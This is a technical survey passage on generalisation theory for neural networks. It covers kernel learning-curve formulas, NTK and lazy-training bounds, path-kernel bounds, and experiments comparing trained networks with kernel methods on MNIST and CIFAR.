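The formula also predicts errors that rise with more data. Canatar and colleagues work out the case of p equal eigenvalues and a target of variance 1. For n below p, the excess error of the interpolator is

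(1 − n/p) + σ²·(n/p)/(1 − n/p).

With p = 1,000 features and noise variance σ² = 0.1, the excess test error is 0.6 at n = 500 training samples, 1.0 at n = 900 and 9.9 at n = 990. At n = 2,000, where the model can no longer fit every label, it is 0.1. The peak near n = p, part of the pattern known as double descent, comes entirely from the variance. A large enough ridge penalty removes it.

Simon and colleagues prove one part of the theory exactly. When δ = 0, the learnabilities over any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to n for every training set. This total is the same for every kernel, so a kernel can learn some functions better only by learning others worse. Combined with the formula, this shows that parity functions are hard to learn for all rotation-invariant kernels, including the NTK of a fully connected network. For the parity of all d input bits, with d odd, the error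 is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². With 21 bits and 100,000 examples, this lower bound is 0.82, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

### Predictions and bounds

The formula gives the approximate error for one distribution, averaged over training sets, whereas a generalisation bound holds with high probability over the training set. The error on a particular training set can lie above or below the formula's value. Because the formula describes one specific target, its value can be far smaller than a minimax rate, and it includes the constants that rates leave out. It also applies to targets with infinite norm in the kernel's function space, for which norm-based bounds are vacuous.

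Evaluating the exact error formula requires knowing the data distribution and the target, so Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) call it the "omniscient risk estimate" in *More Than a Toy*. It therefore cannot certify a model as a computable bound could, but it can show which features of a kernel and a task make learning easy.

The usual derivations replace the eigenfunctions' values at the training inputs with Gaussian random variables, an assumption that *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (2026) describes as unrealistic. Later proofs weaken this assumption. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) proves that, with high probability, the error of a predictor trained on a single training set differs from the formula's value by a small relative amount. The proof requires that the leading eigenfunctions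 rarely take extreme values and that the remaining ones contribute almost a multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix. For inputs on a sphere, the relative difference is at most d^(−1/4) up to constants and logarithms, and d^(−1/4) is 0.1 for d = 10,000. The theorem gives both upper and lower bounds on the predictor's error.

### How well the predictions fit

Canatar and colleagues applied the formula to the NTK of a two-layer network on pairs of MNIST digits, averaging over 50 training sets. It closely matched the measured errors, including the faster learning of 0 against 1 than of 8 against 9. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, so the difference came from the labels, which lie more along the leading eigenfunctions for 0 against 1. The formula also matched Gaussian-kernel regression on MNIST and CIFAR10, including the peak that appeared with added label noise.

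Misiakiewicz and Saeed tested it on MNIST with up to 20,000 images and no ridge penalty, using the NTK of a ReLU network of depth 5 and two Gaussian kernels. The agreement was again close. However, they obtained the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from 25,000 images, more than the largest training set whose error they predicted.

The formula describes real networks only to the extent that they behave like kernel regression. Canatar and colleagues tested it on a network with 50,000 hidden neurons and a linear target in 25 dimensions. The network's error matched the prediction up to a certain sample size. With more samples, the finite width added to the error. Simon and colleagues trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 500 on small synthetic tasks and two-class image data, and found good agreement with the formula. In one experiment the agreement held down to a width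 of 20, far below what the theorems on lazy training require.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, estimate the kernel's eigenvalues without using a large kernel matrix. For rotation-invariant kernels, they approximate the eigenfunctions by products of Hermite polynomials (the orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data) in the principal components of the inputs. The eigenvalue of each product is the variances of its components multiplied together, times a constant that depends on its degree. They can then predict the error on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet images from only the covariance matrix of the inputs and a polynomial decomposition of the labels. The approximation is less accurate for narrow kernels, for the ReLU NTK on low-dimensional data, and for MNIST and tabular data, which are less Gaussian than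 more complex images.

A related estimate needs only the training set. Generalised cross-validation, a method from the 1970s, estimates the squared error of a kernel interpolator as

n · yᵀH⁻²y / (trace H⁻¹)².

Like label complexity, the estimate depends only on the labels and the kernel matrix, but it can be far more accurate. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, H has eigenvalue 36 along the label vector and about 32 in all other directions, so the estimate is (32/36)² ≈ 0.79. The interpolator's output on a new example is about 4/36 ≈ 0.11 times the label, so its true squared error is also 0.79, although it gets nearly all the signs right. With random labels, the estimate and the true error are both about 1. The label-complexity bounds were 1.9 for the original labels and 2.0 for random labels.

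Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that the estimate is accurate simultaneously for all ridge penalties in a range that includes zero, under the same kind of conditions as their theorem on the formula. This does not contradict Bartlett and Long's result, because the estimate uses the training inputs as well as the trained model, and its guarantee excludes badly behaved distributions. Wei and colleagues tested the estimate on kernels built from the gradients of finite residual networks, at random initialisation and after training on ImageNet. It tracked the true error closely over a wide range of sample sizes and ridge penalties, including for a pretrained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100.

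## Bounds computed on real datasets

Generalised cross-validation can closely estimate the error of a kernel method on real images, but it offers no guarantee for badly behaved distributions. Several groups have evaluated guaranteed bounds on image data. These bounds can be judged separately on whether their values are below 1, whether they rank networks or tasks in the order of their generalisation gaps, and whether they shrink with the number of examples n as fast as the test error does.

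### Label complexity on MNIST and CIFAR

Arora and colleagues computed the label complexity yᵀH⁻¹y on images from the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR. Each task had 10,000 training images, which they scaled to length 1 and labelled +1 or −1. They also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 10,000 neurons on each task, using full-batch gradient descent with step size 0.001 until the training loss converged.

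On both data sets, the true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. As the theory predicts, gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than the random ones. It was slowest on artificial labels proportional to the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The theory therefore describes training speed even at a width far below the one its theorem requires.

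To test the bound, Arora and colleagues replaced a growing share of the training and test labels with random signs. The test error and the main term of the bound, √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n), rose along nearly the same curve, but their values can differ. When all the labels are random, every classifier has an error rate of one half, whereas the main term is at least 2 on average.

In *Spectral Analysis of Kernel and Neural Embeddings*, Rahbar, Jorge and colleagues (2019) repeated the calculation for the true labels and obtained a label complexity of 789 on MNIST and 74,670 on CIFAR-10. With n = 10,000, the main term is 0.40 on MNIST and 3.9 on CIFAR-10, so only the MNIST bound is non-vacuous. Their network misclassified about 0.05% of the MNIST test images, so even this bound is about 800 times the test error.

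The CIFAR-10 value is more than three times 20,000, the smallest average complexity that random labels can have on 10,000 images. Small eigenvalues can make the complexity this large. If 1% of the squared length of y lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.001, that part alone contributes 100,000.

Rahbar and colleagues also passed the images through the feature map of a Gaussian kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖²), before feeding them to the two-layer network. The table shows the label complexity for two values of c, along with the main term for n = 10,000.

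| Input to the network | MNIST complexity | MNIST main term | CIFAR-10 complexity | CIFAR-10 main term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 789 | 0.40 | 74,670 | 3.9 |
| Gaussian features, c = 1 | 442 | 0.30 | 16,680 | 1.8 |
| Gaussian features, c = 10 | 9,841 | 1.4 | 1,236 | 0.50 |

With c = 10 the CIFAR-10 bound drops below 1, but the MNIST bound becomes vacuous. Trying a few values of c from a list fixed in advance adds only a small logarithmic term to the bound, so one can validly use the best value for each data set. Rahbar and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian features with a network layer pretrained either on half of the training images or on two other CIFAR-10 classes. This aligned the labels more closely with the kernel's leading eigenvectors. A layer pretrained on separate images is a fixed feature map for the remaining ones, so the theorem still applies to them. Much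 of the bound's size therefore comes from the kernel, and a kernel learned from other data can reduce it.

### Norm-based bounds that grow with the data

Most bounds for deep networks outside the lazy regime use the norms of the trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter evaluated two of them, one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and one by Neyshabur and others. Both bounds multiply the spectral norms of all the weight matrices by a measure of the distance from initialisation, then divide by √n and by the output margin. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For several classes, the output margin is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output.

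In their main experiment, Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, using SGD with step size 0.1 and one example per step. They stopped when 99% of the training images had an output margin of at least 10, so that runs with different training set sizes n were comparable. The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the two bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, using 16 times as much data reduces the test error by a factor of 3.3 and increases the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6.

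The result depends on the training settings, as the table shows. All the networks trained on MNIST with the same stopping rule.

| Network and batch size | Bounds change with n as | Test error changes with n as |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, batch size 1 | n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) |
| Same network, batch size 32 | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) |
| Width 128 | n^0.94 | – |
| Width 2,000 | n^0.79 | – |
| One hidden layer, width 50,000 | n^(−0.066) | n^(−0.35) |

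Larger batches improve the bounds, but as n grows the bounds still fall only about half as fast as the error. The bounds also incorrectly rank networks trained with different batch sizes. At n = 16,384, increasing the batch size reduced the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while the test error rose slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches add noise to the updates, which moves the weights further without harming accuracy.

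Choosing another centre for the ball of weights does not solve the problem. The distance between networks trained from the same initialisation on two independent samples also grew with n, as did the distance between networks trained on two orderings of the same sample. Every network on the straight line between the solutions for two samples had the same test error as those solutions, so a large distance between weights need not mean a large difference in accuracy.

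With the squared loss and training to an average loss of 0.05, the distance from initialisation still grew about as n^0.35, while the test loss fell as n^(−0.38). The growth is therefore not specific to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the weights grow.

For a lazy network with a fixed output margin, the norm-ball bound is proportional to the distance from initialisation divided by √n. If that distance grew as n^0.4, the bound would fall as n^(−0.1), so 16 times as much data would reduce it by only 24%. Measured test error falls much faster.

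These networks were probably not lazy, although Nagarajan and Kolter did not measure how much the NTK changed. In a lazy network, the spectral norms stay close to their initial values whatever the sample size. Here their product grew about 16-fold when n grew 16-fold, so the norm of a typical matrix grew by more than half. The step size of 0.1 also suggests that the networks were not lazy. One earlier analysis of lazy training, by Li and Liang, requires a step size of about n^(−1.2) and batches of at least about √n examples. Another, by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, requires a step size inversely proportional to the width, and its bound falls only as n^(−0.16). The experiments are therefore evidence against norm-based bounds for ordinary training, but they do not directly test the theorems for lazy networks.

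### A kernel built from the training path

Instead of assuming that the weights stay near their start, one can record the path they take. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels*, do this for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The weights W(s) move along the negative gradient of the average training loss, so the loss on any example z, whether or not it belongs to the training set, changes at the rate

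−(1/n) Σᵢ ⟨∇ℓ(W(s); z), ∇ℓ(W(s); zᵢ)⟩.

Adding up these changes from time 0 to time t gives an exact formula for the loss after training,

ℓ(W(t); z) = ℓ(W(0); z) − (1/n) Σᵢ K_t(z, zᵢ; S),

where K_t(z, z′; S) = ∫₀ᵗ ⟨∇ℓ(W(s); z), ∇ℓ(W(s); z′)⟩ ds is the loss path kernel. It measures how far training steps on z′ reduced the loss on z over the whole run. The formula holds for every differentiable network of any width. By the chain rule, each inner product is the current NTK value multiplied by the slopes of the loss at the two examples. In the lazy regime the NTK factor stays fixed and only the slopes change.

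For example, let the model be a single number W that starts at 0, with loss ½(W − z)² and one training example, z₁ = 1. Then W(s) = 1 − e^(−s), and K_t(1, 1) tends to ½, the initial loss on the training example. For a new example z = 0.5, the kernel value tends to 0 because training first lowers the loss on that example, then raises it by the same amount as W passes 0.5 and approaches 1.

Each possible training set S′ produces its own path, kernel and final loss function. Chen, Huang and colleagues take the set of all these loss functions whose norm under their own kernel is within a limit, and bound the set's Rademacher complexity. One of their two estimates uses the size of the kernel and the range of its values over different training sets. The other uses the largest average difference, on the examples in S, between the losses of two trained networks. This is a reachable-set bound in the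 strict sense, and they describe it as a uniform-convergence bound.

The bound was evaluated on a two-layer network trained to distinguish MNIST digits 1 and 7, with 1,000 training images and training time t = 1,000. The values omit the constants hidden in each bound's order of growth.

| Bound | Network | Value |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | width 100 | 55,957 |
| Norm-based bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | width 100 | 140.7 |
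| Loss path kernel, largest value over 100 sampled training sets | width 100 | 0.03 |
| Loss path kernel, extrapolated to the supremum | width 100 | 0.06 |
| Cao and Gu's label-complexity bound | infinite width | 1.44 |
| Loss path kernel, largest value over sampled training sets | width 1,000 | 0.026 |

The values for the loss path kernel are estimates of the Rademacher complexity. The bound on the generalisation gap doubles them and adds 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.13 for δ = 0.05. The full bound for the smaller network is therefore about 0.19, or 0.25 with the extrapolated value, and both are non-vacuous. In a separate experiment, the estimate and the generalisation gap both rose with the share of random labels.

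The weak point is the supremum, which the theorem takes over every training set that the distribution can produce, including one with 1,000 images of the digit 1 and none of 7. A network trained on that set would label every 7 as a 1, so the second estimate would be large. Restricting the theorem to typical training sets excludes this case and only slightly lowers the probability with which the bound holds, but typical sets can also make the supremum large. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the classifier trained on the noise-reversed copy of S misclassifies all of S, so the true supremum is close to 1. A hundred independent samples would almost never include such a copy, so all the classifiers trained on them would be accurate on S and the sampled maximum would be close to zero. The small values on MNIST therefore show that typical runs agree with one another, which is weaker than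 what the theorem requires.

The extra training sets also make the estimate compute-intensive. A held-out set of 1,000 images would give the error rate to within 0.043 with 95% confidence, using far less compute than training on 100 further samples. The calculation is more useful for explaining why a network generalises than for certifying that it does.

For infinitely wide networks, Chen, Huang and colleagues also derive a formula that needs no sampling. If the slope of the loss is at most 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most

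(B√t/n) · √(Σᵢⱼ |K(xᵢ, xⱼ)|),

where K is the fixed NTK and B² is the limit on the squared norm. Unless most pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular, the double sum grows as n², and the bound does not shrink with n. With an average kernel value of 0.1 and t = 1,000, it equals 10B. The small value for the network of width 1,000 comes from sampling, not from this formula.

### A version that needs only one training run

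*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes the supremum by combining uniform convergence with algorithmic stability. It assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and has gradients that are bounded and change at a limited rate. Replacing one of the n training examples then moves the weights at time t by an amount of order 1/n. A small change in the path changes the loss path kernel only slightly, so kernels from different training sets concentrate around their average. The bound can therefore use the kernel from the actual run instead of the largest one.

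The theorem bounds the generalisation gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

Γ + ε + 3√(log(4n/δ)/(2n)), where

Γ = (2/n) · √(Rₙ(W(0)) − Rₙ(W(t))) · √(Σᵢ ∫₀ᵗ ‖∇ℓ(W(s); zᵢ)‖² ds).

The first square root contains the total fall in training loss, and the second adds up the squared gradient lengths on individual examples along the path. Computing Γ requires only the training run. It stays small if the gradients shrink quickly, and label noise raises it because fitting the wrong labels keeps the gradients large for longer.

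For non-convex losses, the remaining term ε is clearly smaller than the other terms only for short training, because the stability estimate grows exponentially with t. A cruder estimate, of order √(t/n), covers longer runs. If t grows in proportion to n, ε no longer shrinks as n grows, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested Γ on a two-layer network with 400 neurons, trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. Γ followed the measured gap well, rising at first and then levelling off, while the norm-based bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky was 12,557. They also trained an 18-layer residual network on all of CIFAR-10, where Γ grew with the gap as the network began to overfit. These comparisons use Γ alone, and the full guarantee is noticeably larger. In the cat-and-dog experiment t was 80, so √(t/n) is 0.14 before any constant, and the last term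 of the theorem adds 0.12 for δ = 0.05.

In the lazy regime Γ leads back to label complexity. Take the two-layer ReLU network with the squared loss, ±1 labels and zero initial output. The training loss falls from ½ to 0, and each example's squared gradient length is half its squared error. The squared errors, summed over the examples and integrated over the whole run, equal (n/2)·yᵀH⁻¹y. Substituting these values gives

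Γ = √(yᵀH⁻¹y/(2n)),

half the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound, though for a different loss. With the label complexities that Rahbar and colleagues computed, it is 0.20 on MNIST and 1.9 on CIFAR-10. Training to convergence also makes ε large. Fitting the slowest component of the labels takes a time of order n/λ₀, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. Since λ₀ is at most ½, √(t/n) is then above 1.

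The bound can improve on a fixed kernel when the network learns features. Chen, Wang and colleagues consider a target that depends on the input through one unknown direction, which a two-layer network learns first. Γ tends to zero when n is large compared with d^(s/2+2), where s is the lowest degree in the target's Hermite polynomial expansion. Kernel methods need about d^p examples for a polynomial target of degree p. The path-based bound is therefore better only when p exceeds s/2 + 2, for example when s = 2 and p = 4.

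Path kernels also exist for more realistic training methods. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) writes the expected output of a network trained with random batches as a weighted sum over training examples. Momentum gives past gradients exponentially decaying weights, and adaptive methods rescale the gradients in the kernel at each step. A generalisation bound would also need to control how much these kernels vary from one training set to another.

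### Path length and tangent sensitivity

A shorter description of the run uses only the length of its path. Liu, Yang, Hayou and Li (2022), in *From Optimization Dynamics to Generalization Bounds via Łojasiewicz Gradient Inequality*, assume a condition called Uniform-LGI. It requires the gradient to stay large wherever the training loss is large:

‖∇Rₙ(W)‖ ≥ c · Rₙ(W)^ν along the path, with ν between ½ and 1,

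if the smallest possible training loss is zero. Under gradient flow, the length of the path is then at most Rₙ(W(0))^(1−ν)/(c(1−ν)), and a bound on the networks within that distance of W(0) covers the trained one.

For a lazy network with the squared loss and ±1 labels, the condition holds with ν = ½ and c = √(2λ₀/n), and the maximum path length is √(n/λ₀). This is the distance for the worst possible labels, since the label complexity yᵀH⁻¹y is at most n/λ₀. The bound is smaller for learnable labels only if it uses the larger value of c that holds along the actual path. For example, if the labels lie along a single eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the length becomes √(n/λ), the square root of the label complexity.

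In *Optimization dependent generalization bound for ReLU networks based on sensitivity in the tangent bundle*, Rácz, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) bound the Rademacher complexity of the networks that gradient descent can reach from a given start. Their bound uses tangent sensitivity, which measures how quickly the network's weight gradients change when the input changes. If the gradients at two nearby inputs stay similar throughout training, gradient descent cannot easily give those inputs very different outputs. The bound has no explicit dependence on depth, and they tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

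Both methods, like the two path-kernel bounds, apply uniform convergence to networks near or along the training path.

### Large comparisons of generalisation measures

A bound far above 1 may still rank networks correctly by generalisation gap, since multiplying every value by 1,000 leaves the order unchanged. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks with varied settings such as width, depth, batch size and learning rate. They computed more than 40 measures for each network and scored each measure by rank correlation, which reflects how often the network with the larger value also has the larger generalisation gap. Many norm-based measures did poorly, and some tended to give the reverse order. Sharpness measures, which record how much the training loss rises when the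 weights change slightly, did better.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) evaluates measures by their worst case over groups of comparisons, because average correlations can hide failures. It also varies the size of the training set. Every measure tested failed in some groups. A measure can therefore rank networks well when only the width changes but fail when the amount of data changes.

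A bound can pass some of the three tests and fail others. Classical bounds based on counting weights shrink at about the right rate, as 1/√n compared with the measured n^(−0.43), but their values are enormous, and they rise with width even where wider networks generalise better. On MNIST, Arora and colleagues' bound is below 1 and orders sets of labels by difficulty, but it does not contain the width, so it cannot be used to predict which of two networks of different widths will generalise better.

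A quantity that is not a bound can also rank architectures usefully. Chen, Huang and colleagues simplified their bound by dropping the supremum, added the training loss, and computed the resulting score for 100 randomly chosen image-classification architectures after one or two passes through the data. The score correlated strongly with test error. Picking the architecture with the lowest score after two passes gave 93.79% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 94.37% for the best architecture in the search space. The training loss may account for part of this success, because architectures that learn quickly in the first two passes often end up more accurate.

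## Whether ordinary networks train in the lazy regime

The theorems on lazy training describe a practical network only if the gradients of its output with respect to its weights stay nearly fixed during training. Researchers have tested this by making the same network more or less lazy, comparing trained networks with kernel regression on the matching NTK, and tracking the NTK during ordinary training. Most of the evidence shows that standard training from random weights is not lazy, and that on image data the change in features improves accuracy. Fine-tuning a pretrained model is the main exception.

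### Changing the scale of one network

A larger output scale makes a model lazier, so an experimenter can vary laziness without changing the architecture. Chizat and colleagues first did this with synthetic data. A teacher network with three ReLU neurons labelled 1,000 random inputs in 100 dimensions, and a student network with 50 neurons learned from them. As the standard deviation of the student's initial weights increased, its test loss rose and then levelled off at the linearised model's test loss. They also plotted the lowest test loss at any point in training, to check that the rise was not caused by overfitting late in training.

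A two-dimensional version with 15 inputs and 20 neurons shows the cause. Neurons with small initial weights turned until they pointed in the teacher's directions, while those with large initial weights hardly moved and fitted the same labels without finding those directions. As the width m grew, test error became high with the factor 1/√m in front of the sum but stayed close to zero with the factor 1/m.

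On CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, at scales from 1 to 10⁷. Test accuracy fell substantially as the scale grew, then levelled off. To improve the chances of lazy training performing well, they also widened VGG-11 eightfold and a residual network sevenfold, and compared ordinary training with training at scale 10⁷. At that scale, every ReLU neuron they checked was active on the same inputs before and after training.

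| Model on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide residual network, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide residual network, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Linear classifier on random features | – | 84.2% |

The lazy networks did worse than a linear method that learns no features, which suggests that something besides frozen features lowered their accuracy. Their training accuracy was also low, although they had far more weights than examples. Very small eigenvalues in their NTK matrices slowed the fitting. The gap of about 30 points therefore reflects both fixed features and incomplete training.

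### Trained networks and their own kernels

Kernel regression avoids the second problem because it solves for the fitted function directly. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave the first efficient exact algorithm for the NTK of convolutional networks. Their best kernel reached about 77% on CIFAR-10, ten points above earlier results for kernels of this type. The corresponding finite network was only six points better once they removed batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, compared the 77% with 96% for a residual network, but the two models also differ in architecture and training methods.

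Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, systematically compared finite networks with kernel regression using the infinite-width NTK, across three architectures. They first trained the finite networks with a small step size, as the theory requires. They then added methods that practitioners use. They trained the networks with weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights), larger steps, early stopping and extra images made by flipping and cropping. For the kernels, they used whitening, a preprocessing step, and the same kinds of extra images.

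| Architecture | Network, small steps | NTK | Network, all methods | NTK, whitening and extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 47.8% | 58.1% | 67.4% | 61.5% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.7% | 66.6% | 83.0% | 70.5% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.3% | 77.0% | 86.5% | 83.7% |

In the conditions closest to the theory, the kernel outperforms the trained network in two of the three rows. Much of the fully connected network's deficit is noise from the random initial weights, since averaging the predictions of many such networks closed the gap. With pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image, the trained network outperforms the kernel. With all the methods added, the networks outperform the kernels in every row, and the architecture without pooling gains the most. Weight decay and large steps both break the link to the NTK even at large width,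 so these gains come from training that the theorems for the lazy regime do not cover.

The experiments also show that linearised networks can be very slow to fit. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues trained the linearised version of the pooled network for more than ten million steps, and it still reached only about 70% accuracy on test images, against 77% for the exact kernel. Slow fitting accounts for this gap and probably explains part of the low accuracy that Chizat and colleagues found. Exact kernels are also slow to compute, and one for the pooled architecture on all of CIFAR-10 took around 1,200 GPU hours.

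### Learning curves and a kernel that keeps changing

Comparing two methods at one sample size can mislead, because their ranking may change as the data grow. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) therefore compared learning curves in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10, and fitted the test error to n^(−β), where n is the sample size. They used the scaling under which an infinitely wide network is exactly a kernel method, so any difference between the network and the kernel had to come from finite width.

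| Predictor | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times more |
| NTK at infinite width | 0.213 | 26 times more |
| NTK of the finite network at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times more |

The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues varied its width from 16 to 1,024 channels, its step size by factors of three and ten, and its stopping rule. The exponent of its learning curve stayed between about 0.26 and 0.33. A correct bound on a lazy predictor's error cannot fall faster than the error itself, so no theorem that ties the network to its initial kernel can explain the network's learning curve on this task.

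With 4,000 training images, test error fell as the network widened, then rose towards the error of the infinite-width NTK. The effect was stronger in an experiment with 1,000 images of house numbers, where Vyas and colleagues were able to train networks with widths up to 4,096.

Vyas and colleagues also extracted the NTK at different times during training. The network and its linearised version performed alike for about 140 batches, or half a pass through the data. Their performance then diverged, and the extracted kernel improved as a power law in training time until the network fitted more than 95% of its training images. Earlier studies had reported that the kernel changes quickly for a few passes and then slows down. Vyas and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of logarithmic axes, which suit power laws.

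A kernel extracted at the end of training matched the network's accuracy when refitted on the same number of examples. However, no single extracted kernel had the network's learning curve. When Vyas and colleagues took the kernel of a network trained on 16,000 images and refitted it on different amounts of data, its learning curve had an exponent of only 0.103. The features have to keep improving with n to produce the network's learning curve.

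### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements extend this picture to language models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained GPT models with 124 million weights on web text, using six optimisers. They tested whether lazy training could explain why the loss differences between validation tokens are nearly the same whichever optimiser trains the model. After 5,000 steps, both the weights and the hidden states (the network's internal activations) were far from their initial values. Large weight changes alone would not prove that training is non-linear, but substantial changes in the hidden states mean that the features have changed. An overview, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), likewise describes practical networks as often operating far from the lazy limit.

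Some smaller networks become lazy partway through training. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) tracks the NTK of a network fitted to data from deep inelastic scattering, in which particles such as electrons probe the proton. Early in training, more and more eigenvalues of the kernel rise above a threshold. Later, the largest eigenvalues stay roughly constant and the smaller ones grow slowly, so a linear model describes the rest of training well. In similar fits, *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) compares a network with layers of 28 and 20 neurons to one with two layers of 100. The larger network entered the lazy phase later, the opposite of what a simple reading of the infinite-width theory predicts.

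The generalisation theorems still do not apply to a network that becomes lazy only after the early phase of training, because by then its kernel depends on the training labels.

The size of the change also depends on the architecture. *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) compares the kernels of a wide network and a deep one before and after 60 epochs of training. On CIFAR-10, the deep network's kernel was less accurate than the wide network's before training and significantly more accurate afterwards.

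Whether lazy networks learn features depends partly on how features are defined. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features in the lazy regime can be defined so that they change during training and carry information about relations between inputs, even though each neuron's activation converges to its initial value. The comparisons with kernels still hold, because a lazy network predicts like a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the labels.

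### Why a fixed kernel needs more examples

Separation theorems prove that, for certain target functions, a kernel method needs far more data than a network that learns features. Many of the proofs work by counting dimensions.

Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d = 100 dimensions, and the target is q(θᵀx), where θ is an unknown direction and q is a polynomial of degree 4 chosen so that the target is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. A kernel method trained on inputs x₁, …, xₙ predicts with a weighted sum of the functions K(·, x₁), …, K(·, xₙ). The labels affect only the weights, so the prediction always lies in a space of at most n dimensions that the training inputs determine.

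On this sphere, the degree-4 polynomials uncorrelated with all polynomials of lower degree form a space of 4,416,225 dimensions. If θ is equally likely to point in any direction, the target has no preferred direction in that space. A kernel method with n examples predicts from an n-dimensional space of functions, which therefore captures on average at most n/4,416,225 of the target's variance. With 10,000 examples, that is 0.23%, so the average error is at least 99.77% of the error from always predicting zero. Getting the average error down to half that of always predicting zero takes at least 2.2 million examples. The argument holds for every kernel chosen before the labels are known, including the NTK of any architecture. For degree p, the space has about d^p/p! dimensions, so the required sample grows as d^p.

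A method that chooses its features after seeing the labels can do much better than a kernel. If each input coordinate has variance 1, and half of the target's variance comes from a linear function of θᵀx and half from the quartic one, then the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set is a vector of length 0.71 along θ plus a random error of length about √(d/n). With 10,000 examples the error has length 0.1, which puts the estimated direction about 8 degrees off. Fitting a quartic function of the input's projection onto this direction leaves roughly 8% of the quartic part unexplained, compared with more than 99% for any kernel.

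Gradient descent can find this direction. The first step moves each ReLU neuron along plus or minus the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the inputs on which the neuron is active, and this sum points roughly along θ. In a lazy network, the step is tiny compared with the neuron's initial weights, so the neuron barely turns. If the initial weights are small, the neuron turns towards θ, as in the two-dimensional experiment of Chizat and colleagues.

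The example depends on the linear part of the target. For the purely quartic target, the average of yᵢxᵢ is zero apart from random error, and finding θ is much harder. The difficulty grows with s, the lowest degree in the target's Hermite expansion. According to the literature review by Chen, Wang and colleagues, gradient methods usually need d^s or d^(s/2) samples, depending on the method. The advantage over kernels, which need d^p, is therefore largest when s is small and p is large.

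Several theorems separate neural networks from kernel methods. Colin Wei and others proved in 2019 that on XOR data in d dimensions, every classifier built on the NTK needs about d² examples, while the network that minimises a loss with weight decay needs only about d. Their result doesn't show that training finds this network. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang note that later work used their techniques to prove that multi-layer networks learn classes of functions that no kernel method learns efficiently. In the version by Allen-Zhu and Li, the advantage comes from hierarchical learning, in which early layers learn a simple part of the target and later layers build a harder part from it.

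The gap between kernels and networks depends on the inputs as well as the target. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) studies inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. If the target depends on the directions with the most variation, kernels lose much of their disadvantage. In the extreme case where the inputs vary in only 5 of the 100 dimensions, the space of quartic functions has 55 dimensions instead of 4.4 million, and a few hundred examples can be enough for a kernel. Much of the variation in natural images is in a small number of directions, which may be why the measured learning curves have exponents of 0.31 and 0.21, a much smaller gap than in the worked example.

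### Where kernels do well

*Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) reports that NTK predictors outperformed the corresponding finite networks on a collection of small classification tasks. They also slightly beat random forests, which had been the best general method on those tasks. A few hundred examples provide little information for learning features, and the width of an ordinary network can far exceed the number of examples, as the lazy theorems require.

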